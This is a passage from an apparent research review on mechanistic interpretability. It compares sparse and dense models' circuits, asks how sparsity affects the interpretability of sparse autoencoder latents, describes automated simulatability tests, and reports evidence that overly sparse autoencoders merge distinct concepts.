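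This weakens the idea that small circuits require sparse training. Zhang points out that pruning keeps the model's original units while this method creates new ones, so the choice of units may matter as much as when sparsity is imposed.

Even a claim that a dense and a sparse model use the same circuit depends on the method. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained models to predict steps in simple proofs, then compared the ten most important attention heads in a dense model and a 75% sparse one. The two sets of heads overlapped a lot, but much of the overlap came from always breaking ties between equally important heads in the same way. When they broke ties at random, the overlap fell sharply.

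### Are sparser autoencoders more interpretable?

Sparse autoencoders don't change the model's weights. They limit how many entries on their list can be active at once. Researchers often call these entries features, but this report calls them latents because they are not inputs to the model. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024), people rated latents as more interpretable than ordinary units. The circuits built from latents were still large, with thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges, according to Gao and colleagues.

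That comparison doesn't show whether a sparser autoencoder is better than a less sparse one. It may not even show that autoencoders are necessary, since *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reports that a language model's computation can be described just as sparsely using its ordinary units.

Most later studies replace human raters with an automated test. A language model describes a unit from the texts that activate it most, then uses the description to predict whether new texts will activate it. This tests simulatability, with a language model in place of a person.

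Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, used it on a small model trained on children's stories, in which only eight of the 8,192 units in each layer can be active at once. Predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 66.7% for a dense model of the same width. Guessing would score 50%. Limiting the number of active units made each one easier to describe in this model.

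For autoencoders, the results are more mixed. *SAEBench* (2025) reports that having fewer active latents often makes them easier to interpret but makes the autoencoder less accurate at reproducing the model's activations. It suggests 50 to 150 active latents as a compromise. In *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025), two standard designs tended to be less interpretable with 128 active latents than with 32. A third design, trained to work at every level of sparsity up to 128, scored almost the same at both. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), joining several autoencoders together made many latents active at once, but these latents still scored higher than those of enlarged single autoencoders.

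The length of the list also matters. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched latents from image models to human-labelled concepts, then changed those concepts in the images. With longer lists, the matched latents could respond less reliably to the changes.

An autoencoder can also be too sparse. Suppose half of a model's inputs contain only the concept "dog", and the other half contain "dog" and "lead". If only one latent can be active, an autoencoder with separate latents for the two concepts has to leave one out for half the inputs. An autoencoder with one latent for "dog" and another for "dog and lead" reproduces everything perfectly, so training favours it, even though the model represents the two concepts separately.

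*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows this with artificial data built from 50 known concepts, with an average of 11 present at a time. An autoencoder with 11 active latents recovered all 50. When limited to five, the trained autoencoder mixed concepts together, which gave it a lower error (2.73) than an autoencoder with the correct concepts (4.88). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tested a real language model and concluded that most autoencoders in common use are too sparse.

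An automated description test could miss this problem, because a clear description such as "a dog on a lead" would correctly predict when the mixed latent is active. A reader would understand the latent but still be wrong about which concepts the model uses.
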